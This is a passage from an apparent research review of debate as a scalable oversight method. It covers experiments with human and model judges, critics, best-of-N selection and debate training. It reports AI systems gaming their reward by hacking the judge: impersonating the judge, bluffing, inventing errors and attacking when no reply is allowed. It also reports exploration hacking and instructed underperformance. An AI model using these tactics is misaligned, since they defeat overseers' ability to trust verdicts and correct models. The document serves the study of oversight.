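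These increases of more than 19 points overstate what voting adds. Majority voting amplifies individuals' leanings, so when most people are wrong, majority votes are wrong even more often, which lowered the groups' starting accuracy. Individually, the same 216 people improved by 13 points.

Comparing groups with single judges after the debate is more informative. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, 190 of 324 people, or 59 percent, were right after the debate. Simple voting was therefore about four percentage points more accurate than a single judge, and weighted voting nearly seven, but both required three times as much human reading. Weighting produced the right answer in only two more groups than simple voting.

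The simple majority did about as well as expected if the judges' errors were independent. Three independent judges who are each right 59 percent of the time produce a correct majority about 63 percent of the time. It would take about 55 such judges to reach 90 percent, the accuracy that Barnes and colleagues hoped to get from one judge in ten minutes. If the judges shared errors, reaching 90 percent would take more judges or be impossible.

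In another experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before it and 62.2 percent after. Their average confidence rose from 56 out of 100 before the debate to 71 by the end.

Weighting votes by confidence works only if confident people are more often right. This was true in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, where judges with confidence of at least 75 were right 74 percent of the time. But in the detective debates, people who reported the highest levels of confidence were right less than half the time. More confident judges were also somewhat more likely to have sided with the debater using a targeted style. If a debater can make people feel sure of a wrong answer, weighting would make their votes count for more.

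### Debaters that learn from their judges

Persuasive skill can help either side of a debate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed a UK policy with either an AI system or another person. The AI shifted their views 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public did, and 5.6 points more than people who had done well in a persuasion tournament. Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, so they resemble consultancy more than debate.

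Persuasive skill may help judges when a debater's opponent has it too. When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments, model judges became more accurate with debate and less accurate with consultancy. Results with human judges fit this pattern only loosely. Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84 percent of the time with skilled human debaters and 78 percent with GPT-4 debaters, but 74 percent with human consultants and 80 percent with GPT-4 consultants. However, people and GPT-4 differed in more than persuasive skill, since GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers.

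No study here trained AI debaters on the verdicts of human judges. The student debaters came closest to such training. They practiced for months, learned the result of each debate and competed on a leaderboard, but Michael and colleagues warn that the students may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too easily. Khan and colleagues selected arguments using a language model's preferences, and Liu and colleagues told their debaters which style to use. All these experiments also assigned the debaters their answers, so the experiments could measure only judge accuracy.

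A rough calculation shows why training could change the results. Suppose the truthful side wins 58 percent of plain debates, as in the main experiment by Carro and colleagues, and a targeted style moves verdicts by 8.6 points. If only the dishonest side uses the style, the truthful side wins about 49 percent of the time, so the reward slightly favors false answers. When both debaters are copies of the same model, however, both will probably learn the style, and its effects might cancel out. But if the style is verbosity, every judge would have more to read and no better chance of being right.

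## What extra rounds and stronger critics do for model judges

Many debate experiments replace the human judge with a weaker language model, which is cheaper and faster. In the simplest experiments, researchers give the debaters instructions or pick the best of several arguments instead of training the debaters. They can then change the number of rounds, the critic or the judge and see how this affects the verdicts.

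### Mixed results in 2024

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, was a broad early test of debate. It used nine sets of two-choice questions and about five million calls to language models. When the questions were about an article the judges could not see, debate helped all but the weakest judge.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared debate with letting the judge answer alone on text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-3.5 judged better with a debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was already as capable as the debaters.

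Three-turn debates were no better than one-turn debates, and picking the most persuasive of four drafts did not noticeably improve verdicts. The researchers took both results as mildly negative signs for training, since picking the best draft roughly imitates training.

Another comparison, in which one debater could choose its own answer, favored debate. Judges rejected that debater's wrong answers much more often than they rejected a consultant's, so debate would have rewarded fewer wrong answers. But they also rejected somewhat more of its right answers. Because most of the chosen answers were right, judges were no more accurate overall than with consultancy.

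### Critics that are free to agree

Elasky and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 and changed the critic's role. A proposer writes a program for a competitive programming problem or attempts a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, which requires inferring a rule from examples of colored grids. The critic examines the answer and decides whether to agree with it. Both then defend their positions for two rounds, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. Elasky and colleagues compared this setup with open consultancy, in which only the proposer argues.

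The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. For each of the labels "correct" and "incorrect", let *TP* be the number of answers that rightly get the label, *FP* the number that wrongly get it, and *FN* the number that should have got it but didn't. Then

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

and macro-F1 is the average for the two labels. Suppose 608 of 1,000 answers are right and the judge accepts them all. Its accuracy is 60.8 percent, but its F1 is 0.756 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

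The table shows, in hundredths, how much debate improved this score over consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict, instead of repeating the debaters.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Own checking, consultancy | Own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
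| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler judge prompt, the first gain shrinks to 7.3 points, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points. In the three successful pairings, debate mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers. The share of all answers that judges wrongly accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share they wrongly rejected changed by less than three points.

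Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of repeating it. Neither condition held in the two pairings that failed. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that ability alone was not enough.

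One of the programs was supposed to build a tree with *n* nodes whose branch sizes added up to a requested total. It rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried three nodes with a total of 3, saw that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

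In another case, the program gave a wrong result when its input was zero, and the critic named that input. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied with a table that listed a special case for zero in the program. The program contained no such case, but the judge accepted the program with 99 percent confidence.

The results cover only five pairings. In each, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the results do not show whether one alone would be enough. The figures on checking come from a language model that reviewed the transcripts, and no human verified its ratings.

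Faulty answer keys can distort such experiments too. Elasky and Nakasako (2026), in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*, found that judges accepted 90 percent of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the program. They later traced this result to the benchmark, in which 57 percent of tasks had at least one problem. One test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which no file system allows. Judges who accepted a sensible program on such a task were marked wrong.

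### Checking the critic or copying it

In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended within three points of the critic's. A judge that copied the critic would also score this close, so the score alone cannot show that a judge checked anything.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases in a category that it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to fail on harder questions, which would lower the judge's recall anyway, but the researchers suspect that much of the judging is "just rubber stamping", even though their prompts told judges to verify the answer themselves. The same judge appeared to check nearly everything in the table above, but those ratings covered only its correct verdicts.

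A test with a stronger judge also suggests that the critic's ability limits the debate score. Elasky and colleagues kept the Qwen debates on code unchanged but replaced the judge with the larger model that had written them. The consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the debate score rose only from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate had brought the weaker judge up to roughly the critic's level, and the stronger judge was already close to that level by itself.

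Telling a judge to verify more carefully can make its verdicts worse. The original instructions told judges to distrust the proposer's defense and trace the program themselves. Some then overruled two debaters who had correctly agreed. One judge claimed that a program would overwrite the last item in a list, even though the previous line prevented that. Removing the instructions raised the smaller Qwen judge's consultancy score by eight points and hardly changed its debate score. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because the model returned more verdicts in the wrong format.

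The number of successes depends on the baseline. After adding mathematics, Elasky and colleagues reported that debate improved on consultancy in five of eight pairings. But in some of these, hearing the proposer's one-sided defense had lowered the judge's score below what it was with the answer alone. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, so debate only reversed the drop caused by consultancy. Compared with showing the judge only the answer, debate raised the score by about five points or more in four of the eight pairings and lowered it by five in one.

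A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 might favor debate because the metric rewards balanced verdicts. The researchers replied that accuracy had also risen in all five successful pairings, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. The commenter also objected that a critic who may agree with the proposer makes the system "a scaffolded grader" instead of an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that their version isn't adversarial. Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026), in *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, also let models defend only answers they believe. Their debates, judged by a weaker model, did better than single-expert baselines on six tasks. These results are clearer evidence that a second opinion helps than that adversarial debate does.

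### What rebuttals add and cost

In the experiments on code and puzzles, a judge that saw only the answer and the critic's opening did about as well as one that also read two rounds of rebuttals. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94 to 99 percent of cases. The critic had reasoned about the answer before taking a position, so its opening usually contained whatever useful evidence it had found.

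With the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, rebuttals changed 132 of 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejecting the answer to accepting it. The rebuttals made this judge more likely to accept an answer, but its macro-F1 didn't improve, so it got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The rebuttals added to the cost. After the proposer had written its answer, a critique and verdict on a programming problem cost about 2 cents with the larger Qwen models, and a full debate cost about 6 cents. For puzzles judged by Claude Opus 4.5, the cost rose from 76 cents to $1.55. A developer who only wants a verdict on one answer might do better to spend the money on a stronger critic.

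Adding more one-sided argument is less promising. When Elasky and colleagues used two independent consultants on the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly and the smaller one got worse.

### Selecting arguments as a stand-in for training

In 2026, the scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment had a model write many answers and arguments, then favored those that did best with the judge. This method, *best-of-N selection*, imitates some of the pressure of training without changing the model.

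The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each question it wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model then gave the probability that each solution was correct. If the solutions are ranked from 1 to *N*, with *N* the judge's favorite, then drawing *n* of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping the best selects the solution ranked *r* with probability

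(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

With 50 solutions, the one the judge rates highest has a 2 percent chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and an 18 percent chance when *n* is 10. The researchers can select critiques the same way, favoring those that most reduce the judge's confidence in the solution. They then measure how often the selected solutions reach the correct answer.

On ten programming problems, selecting the solutions that a judge rated highest raised the proposer's win rate but made its solutions less accurate. This is judge hacking, though nobody had trained the proposer to do it. Adding a critic removed the effect, and adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further.

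Rebuttals also helped on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the puzzle benchmark, but they reduced accuracy on formal proofs written in Lean, where the proposer became better at persuading the judge while its selected proofs became less accurate. Giving the proposer more time to think improved the proofs more than debate did, but debate did better on the other two tasks.

Selecting stronger critiques made almost no difference on average, so most of the benefit came from having any critic. A follow-up comment on the post reports that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped much more than picking the most damaging one. A single critique may contain a lucky mistake or miss an obvious flaw, and averaging reduces the effect of both.

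The experiment was expensive because the number of possible debates multiplies with each round. The critiques and rebuttals for one question took 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. Without rebuttals, it would have taken 2,500 calls, while another round with 20 replies to each rebuttal would have added a million. The experiment needed so many calls because it explored how debaters might adapt. A single debate with one critique and one rebuttal takes only a few.

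The main results come from just 28 questions, though 30 others chosen at random gave a similar pattern. Selection also treats each question separately, so it can't show whether a model would learn a trick that fools the judge on many questions.

### Why the two studies disagree about rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues could detect a rebuttal's effect only if it reversed a verdict, whereas Arcadia Alignment ranked solutions by the judge's confidence, which also captured smaller changes. If a rebuttal raises the judge's confidence in a correct solution from 60 to 70 percent, the verdict stays the same, but the solution may move ahead of several wrong ones.

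The critics also had different instructions. Arcadia's critic had to attack every solution and could never concede, so a proposer with a correct solution always had false objections to answer. When critics could agree, they objected to a correct answer in only about 1 to 11 percent of debates, so rebuttals had much less to correct.

Arcadia had also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. Its critics often announced a flaw, retracted it and moved on to the next. By the time they found a real flaw, the judge had good reason to distrust them. A rebuttal could help the judge tell real flaws from false ones, but it might have been unnecessary if the critics had reasoned privately before writing.

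These differences probably explain much of the disagreement, but neither team tested them separately. Researchers could check whether rebuttals still help by running Arcadia's procedure with a critic that can reason first and agree if it finds no flaw. So far, rebuttals seem most useful when critics have to object to everything.

### Judges who already know the subject

Carro and colleagues gave their debates about science and technology to model judges as well as to people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The table shows how often each judge was right before and after reading a debate.

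| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% (not significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% (not significant) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% (not significant) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Most of these judges already knew the answers, so a debate could more easily confuse than inform them. The human judges started at 41 percent, so they had much more to learn. Consultancy was no safer for Claude Sonnet 4, significantly reducing its accuracy from 84.4 to 76.6 percent.

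The researchers also instructed some judges to hold a false belief about the topic. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20 percent. People with false beliefs had gained more. But a model that keeps an assigned belief may just be following its instructions, so these results are weak evidence about how hard it is to correct a model's actual mistakes.

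Adding rounds of discussion between judges lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 percent in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus, but raised it from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven drawn from different models. Copies of one model tended to switch to the majority's answer, and those that switched had more often been right than wrong beforehand.

### When the gap becomes too wide

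A critic adds little unless it is more capable than the judge, but a wider gap also makes the critic harder to check. A much weaker judge may have to take the critic's word. The 2024 results were an early hint of this, since debate helped neither the weakest judge nor the judge that was as strong as the debaters.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how such gaps affect debate and three other oversight games. In debates over questions that tempt people to repeat common falsehoods, more capable judges performed better. The debaters' overall performance stayed constant as they became more capable, as expected when they argue against each other. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, oversight succeeded more often in debate than in the other games for a given gap in skill ratings, but it became less successful in all four as the overseen system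 grew stronger. Even debate can therefore become unreliable when the gap is large.

How researchers create the gap between debaters and judge also matters. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues include experiments with tool use and argue that earlier debate experiments don't generalize to other oversight protocols. A judge who only lacks a tool may understand its result once a debater supplies it, but one who can't follow the reasoning needs a different kind of help.

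These experiments mostly use free-form debate, in which debaters don't have to split their claims or narrow the dispute, so the proofs about structured debates don't apply. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

A good critic can still sometimes narrow a dispute with a counterexample, which may be hard to find but easy to check. One of Arcadia's programming problems asked how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. For a center with two arms of one point each, the formula gives 6, but the right answer is 5. The first step from the center reaches one end, and reaching the other end takes four more steps on average.

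Two critiques of this solution tested that case. One calculated 6, concluded that the formula matched, and left the judge 59 percent confident in the solution. The other calculated 4, concluded that the formula was wrong, and reduced the judge's confidence to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents the second as a successful counterexample. The formula does fail there, so the verdict was right, but the critic's number was also wrong, and the judge's zero confidence in the solution suggests that it did not detect the critic's error.

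Running the program would have confirmed that it printed 6, but the judge would still have needed to work out or simulate the correct answer. For a disputed research plan, there may be nothing comparable to run. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a sample of questions with known answers before relying on debate, and checking whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The sample would have to include enough cases where the critic is wrong, because a judge that copies a good critic will look competent whenever the critic is right.

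## What happens when models are trained to win debates

In most of the experiments so far, the debaters were not trained on the judge's verdicts. When they are, they more often use arguments that win by exploiting a weakness in the judge, whether or not those arguments are true.

### Training with assigned answers

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge could not see. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had adjusted to match human verdicts, was about four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the same model before this training. Training a consultant to persuade the judge did not produce a similar gain.

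After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. The consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Debaters that did well with this judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge (the correlation between their win rates with the two judges was 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

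Most of debate's advantage came from letting judges hear both sides. Judges were right 68 percent of the time with one consultant, 75 percent with two opposing consultants who hadn't seen each other's cases, and 77 percent with a debate. Rebuttal can therefore account for at most two points of debate's nine-point advantage. Judges also did as well with one-turn debates, which had no rebuttals, as with two-turn debates.

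Because Arnesen and colleagues assigned the debaters their answers, the experiment could not show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

### Training a proposer that chooses its answer

Kenton and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in August 2026. They trained a debater, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on difficult competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. Working alone, the judge solved about 67 percent of the problems set aside for testing. The debater solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook it.

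The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The proposer writes a solution and the critic writes one critique. The judge then votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes go to the proposer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. One model plays both roles, and each role gets about half the training. Both debaters reason privately before they write anything the judge can see.

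For comparison, the researchers trained the proposer with the same judge but no critic. They also trained it with an answer key in place of the judge, to estimate how much improvement was possible.

| Source of the reward | Peak answer accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The exact figure is uncertain because it rests on three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 percent probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

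The difference after the peak matters more. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, so it was winning by hacking the judge. With a critic, answer accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer with an answer key could stop training at the peak, but debate is meant for tasks without an answer key, where nobody would know when to stop.

The researchers tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let *TP* be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, *TN* the wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the wrong answers it accepts and *FN* the right answers it rejects. Then

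MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.73. If the proposer then learns to get 20 of the 25 wrong answers accepted, the judge still classifies 75 of the 100 answers correctly, down from 90, but its MCC falls to 0.19. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

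Without a critic, the proposer learned to add passages that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90 percent of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer that faced a critic did not develop these behaviors, though it still skipped steps and occasionally claimed that a problem was faulty.

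The DeepMind team matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training to check whether the debaters were cycling through strategies without improving, a risk raised in the 2018 paper. Both roles improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycling.

Judge hacking also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from the answer key did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, but the difference was much smaller for the model that learned from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may make the same exploitable errors on all sorts of questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a model could learn tricks from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use them everywhere.

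Simpler defenses did not stop the proposer from hacking the judge. The proposer learned to do so faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, and critics that did not learn alongside the proposer were no better than no critic. Training the critic therefore mattered here, whereas selecting stronger critiques added almost nothing in the best-of-N experiment. This difference suggests that the critic has to adapt as the proposer changes.

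All these results come from mathematics, where the final answer is either right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues are more interested in "fuzzy" tasks, such as getting a coding agent to write code that is maintainable as well as passing its tests. They expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from a plausible story in such tasks.

### The word limit

The critic's word limit was essential to these results. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer arguments. If the critic always wins, right answers get no more reward than wrong ones, and the training signal is lost.

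The team therefore tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the number of words over the limit. All three limits kept training stable. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

The word limit creates a conflict between resistance to judge hacking and judge comprehension. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, and an honest critic can't go over the limit even when doing so would help the judge. The experiment provides little evidence of how much this harms comprehension. Runs with the three limits reached similar peaks, so tripling the limit brought no visible benefit. But a flaw in the design of a study may take longer to explain than a mistake in a calculation, which a critic can often point out in a sentence. The limit probably couldn't have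 been relaxed much further either, because at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate.

The limit did not make the critic honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded, because it received more reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. A critic instructed to attack ended up behaving the same way. Both pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but they also quibbled over the wording of the problems.

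In a separate experiment, the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic whenever the judge reached the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, even though the same model learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones itself. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or it may have changed its initial verdict too rarely.

The judge's task was also harder than in debates that narrow the dispute to one step, because it had to decide whether the final answer was right. A solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer, so a judge that accepted a valid criticism might then have had to solve the problem itself.

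The proposer also took longer to reach its peak in debate training, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems. When one model plays both roles, what it learns in one may also interfere with the other. Separate models would avoid this but need twice the memory.

### A weaker judge and longer debates

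To test debate with a judge that can't solve the problems, the team stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. The proposer then hacked it much faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer answer the critique helped further. With this extra turn, the weakened judge produced almost the same answer accuracy as the normal judge did with a single critique. The extra turn did not help the normal judge.

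With the weakened judge, the critic bluffed constantly and made up statements that it attributed to the proposer. The proposer replied with accusations and emphatic formatting. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw the proposer's reply, and its verdicts improved. These experiments used only model judges, and a human judge might find such an exchange harder to follow.

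Longer debates can also slow learning. Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying the behavior that training is meant to reinforce, so there is nothing to reward. They started with a model trained to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. During debate training, they told both debaters to keep answering health questions wrongly but to answer everything else normally. Accuracy on the other subjects recovered well, though slightly more slowly in longer debates. Accuracy on health questions recovered much more slowly, and extra rounds delayed it considerably.

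What the model learned on other subjects stopped carrying over to health questions, which made up only about 14 percent of the training. When Brown and colleagues raised that share to half, accuracy recovered equally fast on health questions and other subjects. They suspect that longer transcripts make the two kinds of question look more different to the model, but do not yet fully understand the effect. The debaters were not deceiving the judge, which usually penalized them when they tried to underperform.

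Another test involved training a critic that habitually accepted false claims about health. Simulated judges penalized the habit with different probabilities, and the less often they penalized it, the longer it lasted. Even when the judge always penalized it, the critic needed more than 6,000 training steps to raise the share of false claims it caught from about 8 to 74 percent.

Kenton and colleagues had more success with a proposer they had told to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the proposer reached about its usual peak accuracy. The instruction may have been easier to train away because it covered every problem, leaving no separate subject on which the proposer could keep giving wrong answers. The researchers describe this as a relatively mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead might be harder to correct than one told to do so.

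### When the judge rejects right answers

A smaller experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge, but the result was more worrying. Although the proposer's answers improved, the judge increasingly rejected correct ones, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When the debate had four turns, the critic learned to agree at first and attack in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

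| | DeepMind experiment | Smaller experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' original model |
| Problems | Difficult, with much room to improve | Easier, mostly solved before training |
| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, probably over 500 words |
| Last speaker in the main protocol | Critic | Critic |
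| Answer accuracy | Rose, then held up | Rose |
| Judge performance | Held up for longer than without a critic | Fell, mostly through rejecting right answers |

The paper on the smaller experiment attributes the problem to the debate rules. The critic is rewarded only when the judge rejects the solution, so it has no incentive to be honest about a good one, and it speaks last. The paper suggests penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both debaters make their final statements at the same time.

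Kenton and colleagues point instead to the easy problems, which left the debaters and the judge little to learn. They think this is why the other researchers restricted the length of the debaters' reasoning. Easy problems also leave an honest critic few errors to point out. If 95 of 100 solutions are right, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most five debates, compared with 30 if 70 are right, and it must mislead the judge to win any more.

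Neither explanation seems sufficient. The DeepMind critic had the same one-sided incentive and also spoke last, yet the judge still performed well. But that team's preliminary runs went wrong on difficult problems when critiques had no word limit, so this failure doesn't require easy problems. The length of the critiques and the strength of the judge probably matter too. In the smaller experiment, a stronger judge's performance declined more slowly, and in DeepMind's, a critic's bluffs easily swayed a weakened judge. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributed, and the main results of the smaller one come from a single random seed.

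### Do better answers excuse misleading critiques?

A proposer can keep improving while the judge gets worse, as long as right answers still win more often than wrong ones. This also happened when Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic invented errors, training did not stop this, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The proposer's answers still improved about as much as they did with an ordinary critic.

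So misleading critiques may be tolerable if a developer uses debate only for training, discards the critic afterward and relies on the proposer's answers. But the judge must still accept right answers more often than wrong ones. If the critic's attacks cut acceptance of right answers from 90 to 25 percent and of wrong answers from 30 to 5 percent, the gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 20. A developer without an answer key might not notice if the gap disappeared.

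Misleading critiques are a much more serious problem when people use debate to check particular answers, because a judge that rejects most right answers is useless for that. The safety case of Buhl and colleagues, in which debates continue after deployment, would have the same problem. The debaters in these experiments also share one model, so training rewards it for misleading a judge as well as for good solutions. This could affect how it behaves outside debates. Kenton and colleagues cite evidence that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment, but they have not yet measured whether debate training makes a model more or less deceptive in general.

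### What determines how fast a judge fails

Kenton and colleagues expect judge hacking to get worse as the debaters become more capable relative to the judge, but it may depend mainly on how good the judge is. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations with twelve pairings of small models and judges on grade-school mathematics, without a critic. The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four percentage points in any pairing.

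Wang measured how thoroughly a model fooled its judge with

*h* = (*F* − *F*₀) / (1 − *F*₀),

where *F*₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training and *F* is the share it accepted later. One judge with 7 billion parameters went from accepting 16 percent of the smaller model's wrong answers to accepting 47 percent, which gives an *h* of 0.37. A judge from the same family with 1.5 billion parameters went from 45 to 99 percent, for an *h* of 0.98.

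Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be less thoroughly fooled by the end. The speed of hacking also seemed to depend more on the judge's quality than on its lead over the model it was judging. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, *h* reached 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner than with a 7-billion-parameter judge, even though the larger judge faced a stronger model and had a smaller lead over it. Size was not a reliable guide to quality, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families ended up with *h* anywhere from 0.37 to 0.85.

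Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, as Wang acknowledges. DeepMind's weakened judge can't separate them either, because weakening a judge both lowers its quality and widens the gap. If quality matters most, a developer could keep a judge useful by improving it, without having to match every gain in the debaters. But nearly all of the judges in this study were at least as capable as the models they judged, so the study provides very little evidence about scalable oversight, which is meant for judges less capable than the models they judge.

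### Training prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou trained small language models on prover-estimator debate, using questions about long stories. In this form of debate, the estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's sub-claims. Stronger language models, including GPT-5 mini, judged whether the final sub-claims were true.

The estimator learned from labelled sub-claims, which is more help than the original protocol offers. It was trained to minimize its Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability it gave that a sub-claim was true and *y* is 1 if the sub-claim is true and 0 if false. A perfect estimator scores 0, and one that always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers updated the estimator five times for every update to the prover, in line with the theorists' advice.

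Almost nothing improved during training. The estimator's scores fluctuated without a clear trend, and its accuracy stayed around 60 percent. In a sample debate, its probabilities stayed close to 50 percent at every level, even though it had access to the story. The prover's behavior barely changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. Its sub-claims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better than the original 1-billion-parameter models, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

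These failures made one another worse. When sub-claims drifted from the original question, the labels became less informative, so the estimator had less to learn from. With a poor estimator, the prover then had no consistent errors to find.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives are structurally mismatched with what ordinary training can learn, and that scale alone does not explain the failure. Their results do not establish this. The prover barely learned, so the experiment never tested whether a well-trained estimator can keep a strong prover honest. The debates were also short and contained no obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol is meant to solve. More capable models might split claims sensibly from the start.

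The experiment suggests that a small model may lack both skills that the proofs assume, splitting claims sensibly and estimating well, and that rewarding it for winning may not be enough to teach them. Guan and Hou recommend collecting coherent sub-claims and training the estimator on them before the two models compete.

### The cost of answers that others can check

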